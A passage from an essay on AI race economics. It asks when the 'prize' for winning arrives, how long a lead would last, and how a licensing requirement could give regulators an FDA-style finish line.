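The test assumes that one event decides who gets the prize. For the vaccine, that event was authorisation, because the law banned sales before it. AI has no such event. Mowshowitz distinguishes several events, including the development of a system with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. He notes that even self-improvement by AI will probably not begin at one identifiable moment.

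The money may arrive much later than the capability. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, but only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. If the $10 trillion depends on wide use, the prize may be 11 years away even if the capability is one year away. The ratio then falls from 93 to about 8, which still makes the race short. But if income grows gradually as more people use AI, much of the prize is future market income, and the model's division between the two no longer holds.

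The value of winning also depends on how long the lead lasts. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the largest Chinese developer's models were about seven months behind the best American ones. If winning gave a company only today's entire $108 billion annual market for seven months, until a rival caught up, the prize would be worth $63 billion. If that prize were three years away, the ratio would be 0.19, which indicates a long race, whereas a $10 trillion prize three years away would give a ratio of 31.

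A regulator therefore learns more by asking how long a winner could keep its lead than by choosing between forecasts of three and 25 years. It can also influence how long the lead lasts. If a government required companies to get a licence before selling each new AI model, it would create a finish line like FDA approval, and a company that had skipped the required tests could not cross it first.
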